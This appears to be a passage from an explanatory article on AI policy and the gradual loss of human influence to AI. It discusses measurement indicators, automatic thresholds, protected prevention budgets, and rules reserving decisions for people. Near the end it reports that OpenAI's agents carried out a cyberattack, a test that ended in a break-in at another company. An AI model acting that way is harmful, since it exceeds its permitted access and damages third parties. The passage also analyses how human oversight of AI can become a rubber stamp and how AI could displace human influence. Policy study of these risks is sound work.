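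Some officials also distrust the companies that warn them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and opened an investigation into several AI companies, has warned that they could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Altman complained in November that people accuse his company of trying to capture the regulators when it talks about extra precautions, and beg it not to kill everyone when it talks only about going faster.

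Companies' political spending gives officials some grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, but he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules it considers unduly restrictive. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave another $50 million. Reuters reported that the group tried to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, that wealth from AI will buy influence over the rules for AI. But opponents have formed their own group, and Democrats who want stricter rules will control Congress from January.

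### Proposals against gradual disempowerment

Few proposals deal with gradual loss of influence directly. The most basic is to measure it. Besides the economic indicators mentioned earlier, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed culture people still create, how complex legislation has become, and how far governments rely on AI to draft laws and run their security forces. They also suggest tracking whether influence in one area leads to influence in another, for example through AI-assisted lobbying.

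Indicators address institutions' failure to notice slow harms. They could also help with the lack of an agreed unit of measurement, a problem climate scientists never had. But each indicator is open to dispute. Tax law was too complex for most people long before AI, and a novelist who uses AI for half her sentences may have gained influence or lost it. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an unsolved research question.

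A threshold agreed in advance could make a government act on its own measurements. Kulveit and colleagues ask where the critical thresholds lie but do not propose any. For example, a law could automatically introduce a tax on AI profits if labour's share of national income fell from 60% to below 55%. The legislature would have decided how much weight to give the problem while it was still distant. Politicians' incentives would also change, because they would have to vote to stop the tax rather than to introduce it. In the earlier example in which people lose all their influence over 25 years, a rule that took effect after a 10% loss would start in year 3, whereas reformers would not have enough support to pass even the easier law until year 7.

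Thresholds have their own weaknesses. A recession or an oil boom can move labour's share even if AI has no effect. Averaging over two years would filter out some of these swings, but the average would lag about a year behind a steady trend. If people lost their influence over five years instead of 25, they would lose another fifth of it during that year. Companies facing the tax would also have a strong incentive to seek its repeal before it started. Social Security's deadline is likely to force a decision because missing it would hurt tens of millions of voters, whereas this tax would hurt shareholders in AI companies most.

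Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which a government could not divert during a crisis and could change only with a supermajority. This would mainly address the lack of reward for acting, because politicians could no longer cut prevention to fund something voters notice. It might have helped with the disaster budgets that Healy and Malhotra studied. A rule requiring the United States to spend at least a tenth as much on preparedness as on relief would have raised preparedness spending from $195 million a year to about $305 million.

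Officials could still misspend a protected budget, for example by relabelling ordinary programmes as prevention. Sahoo expects some waste but thinks it is worth accepting to keep prevention going. Getting such a rule passed is a larger difficulty. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so the US could adopt one only after a large number of politicians already cared about the problem.

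Both papers also recommend reserving some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues mention legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions. Sahoo thinks people should keep making the most important choices even if AI would make them better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. Such rules address rewards by preventing managers from delegating these decisions for short-term gain. They could also preserve leverage directly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why governments serve their citizens, the most important jobs to reserve may be those in which a refusal matters, such as policing a protest or counting votes, which are not necessarily the jobs people do best.

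Officials can comply with a rule requiring human approval of AI recommendations without reviewing them carefully. An official who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more money a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt restrictions, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. For these reasons, they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

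Sahoo would also restrict corporate political speech, to stop companies from using their economic power to buy political influence. This would not stop their owners and executives from spending their own money, as the Brockmans' donation illustrates.

### Why accurate warnings are not enough

Better advice from AI would not remove institutions' incentives to delay, although some people hope it will solve the problem. Suppose an AI system never deceives anyone and forecasts perfectly. A labour minister learns from it that workers will lose most of their bargaining power within 20 years if employers keep replacing them at the present rate. She no longer has any excuse for not noticing, but the forecast doesn't change her ministry's discount rate or the date of the next election, just as the new survey didn't in the sea wall example. A tax on automation would still anger donors now and win few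 votes before polling day.

Employers could also believe the same forecast and carry on. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each gains 5 by replacing its staff but causes a loss of bargaining power that harms society by 20. If that harm is spread evenly among the employers, each loses only 0.02 from its own decision. Each therefore gains by going ahead, although society suffers a net loss of 15 every time.

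An honest AI adviser is also limited by the questions people ask it. A minister might ask which policy will raise incomes most before the next election, and the true answer could be the one that replaces workers fastest. The system could mention the long-term harm without being asked, but she could ignore it. Good advice might even speed up disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI for help deciding which laws to pass and how to write them, and politicians would have more reason to do so if the help were always accurate.

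There have already been many warnings about AI. Bonta points out in his lawsuit that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before its own agents carried one out. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and his company has kept building more capable models. In a September 2026 poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said that AI had developed too fast. These people may be wrong about the danger, but most of them must already have heard about it.

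More accurate warnings would still help where people honestly disagree, as with the AI company that doubted the risk. Shared, trusted evidence could also help rivals or governments reach an agreement. But they would have to trust the system that produced it, and a government that suspects an AI company of exaggerating risks to shut out competitors may also suspect the company's AI.

A warning is most likely to prompt action when it is specific and whoever receives it would soon suffer from ignoring it. If someone had shown OpenAI on 10 July that its test would end with a break-in at another company, it would probably have cancelled the test. But even a perfect forecast of gradual disempowerment might not identify any one day, company or decision as decisive.
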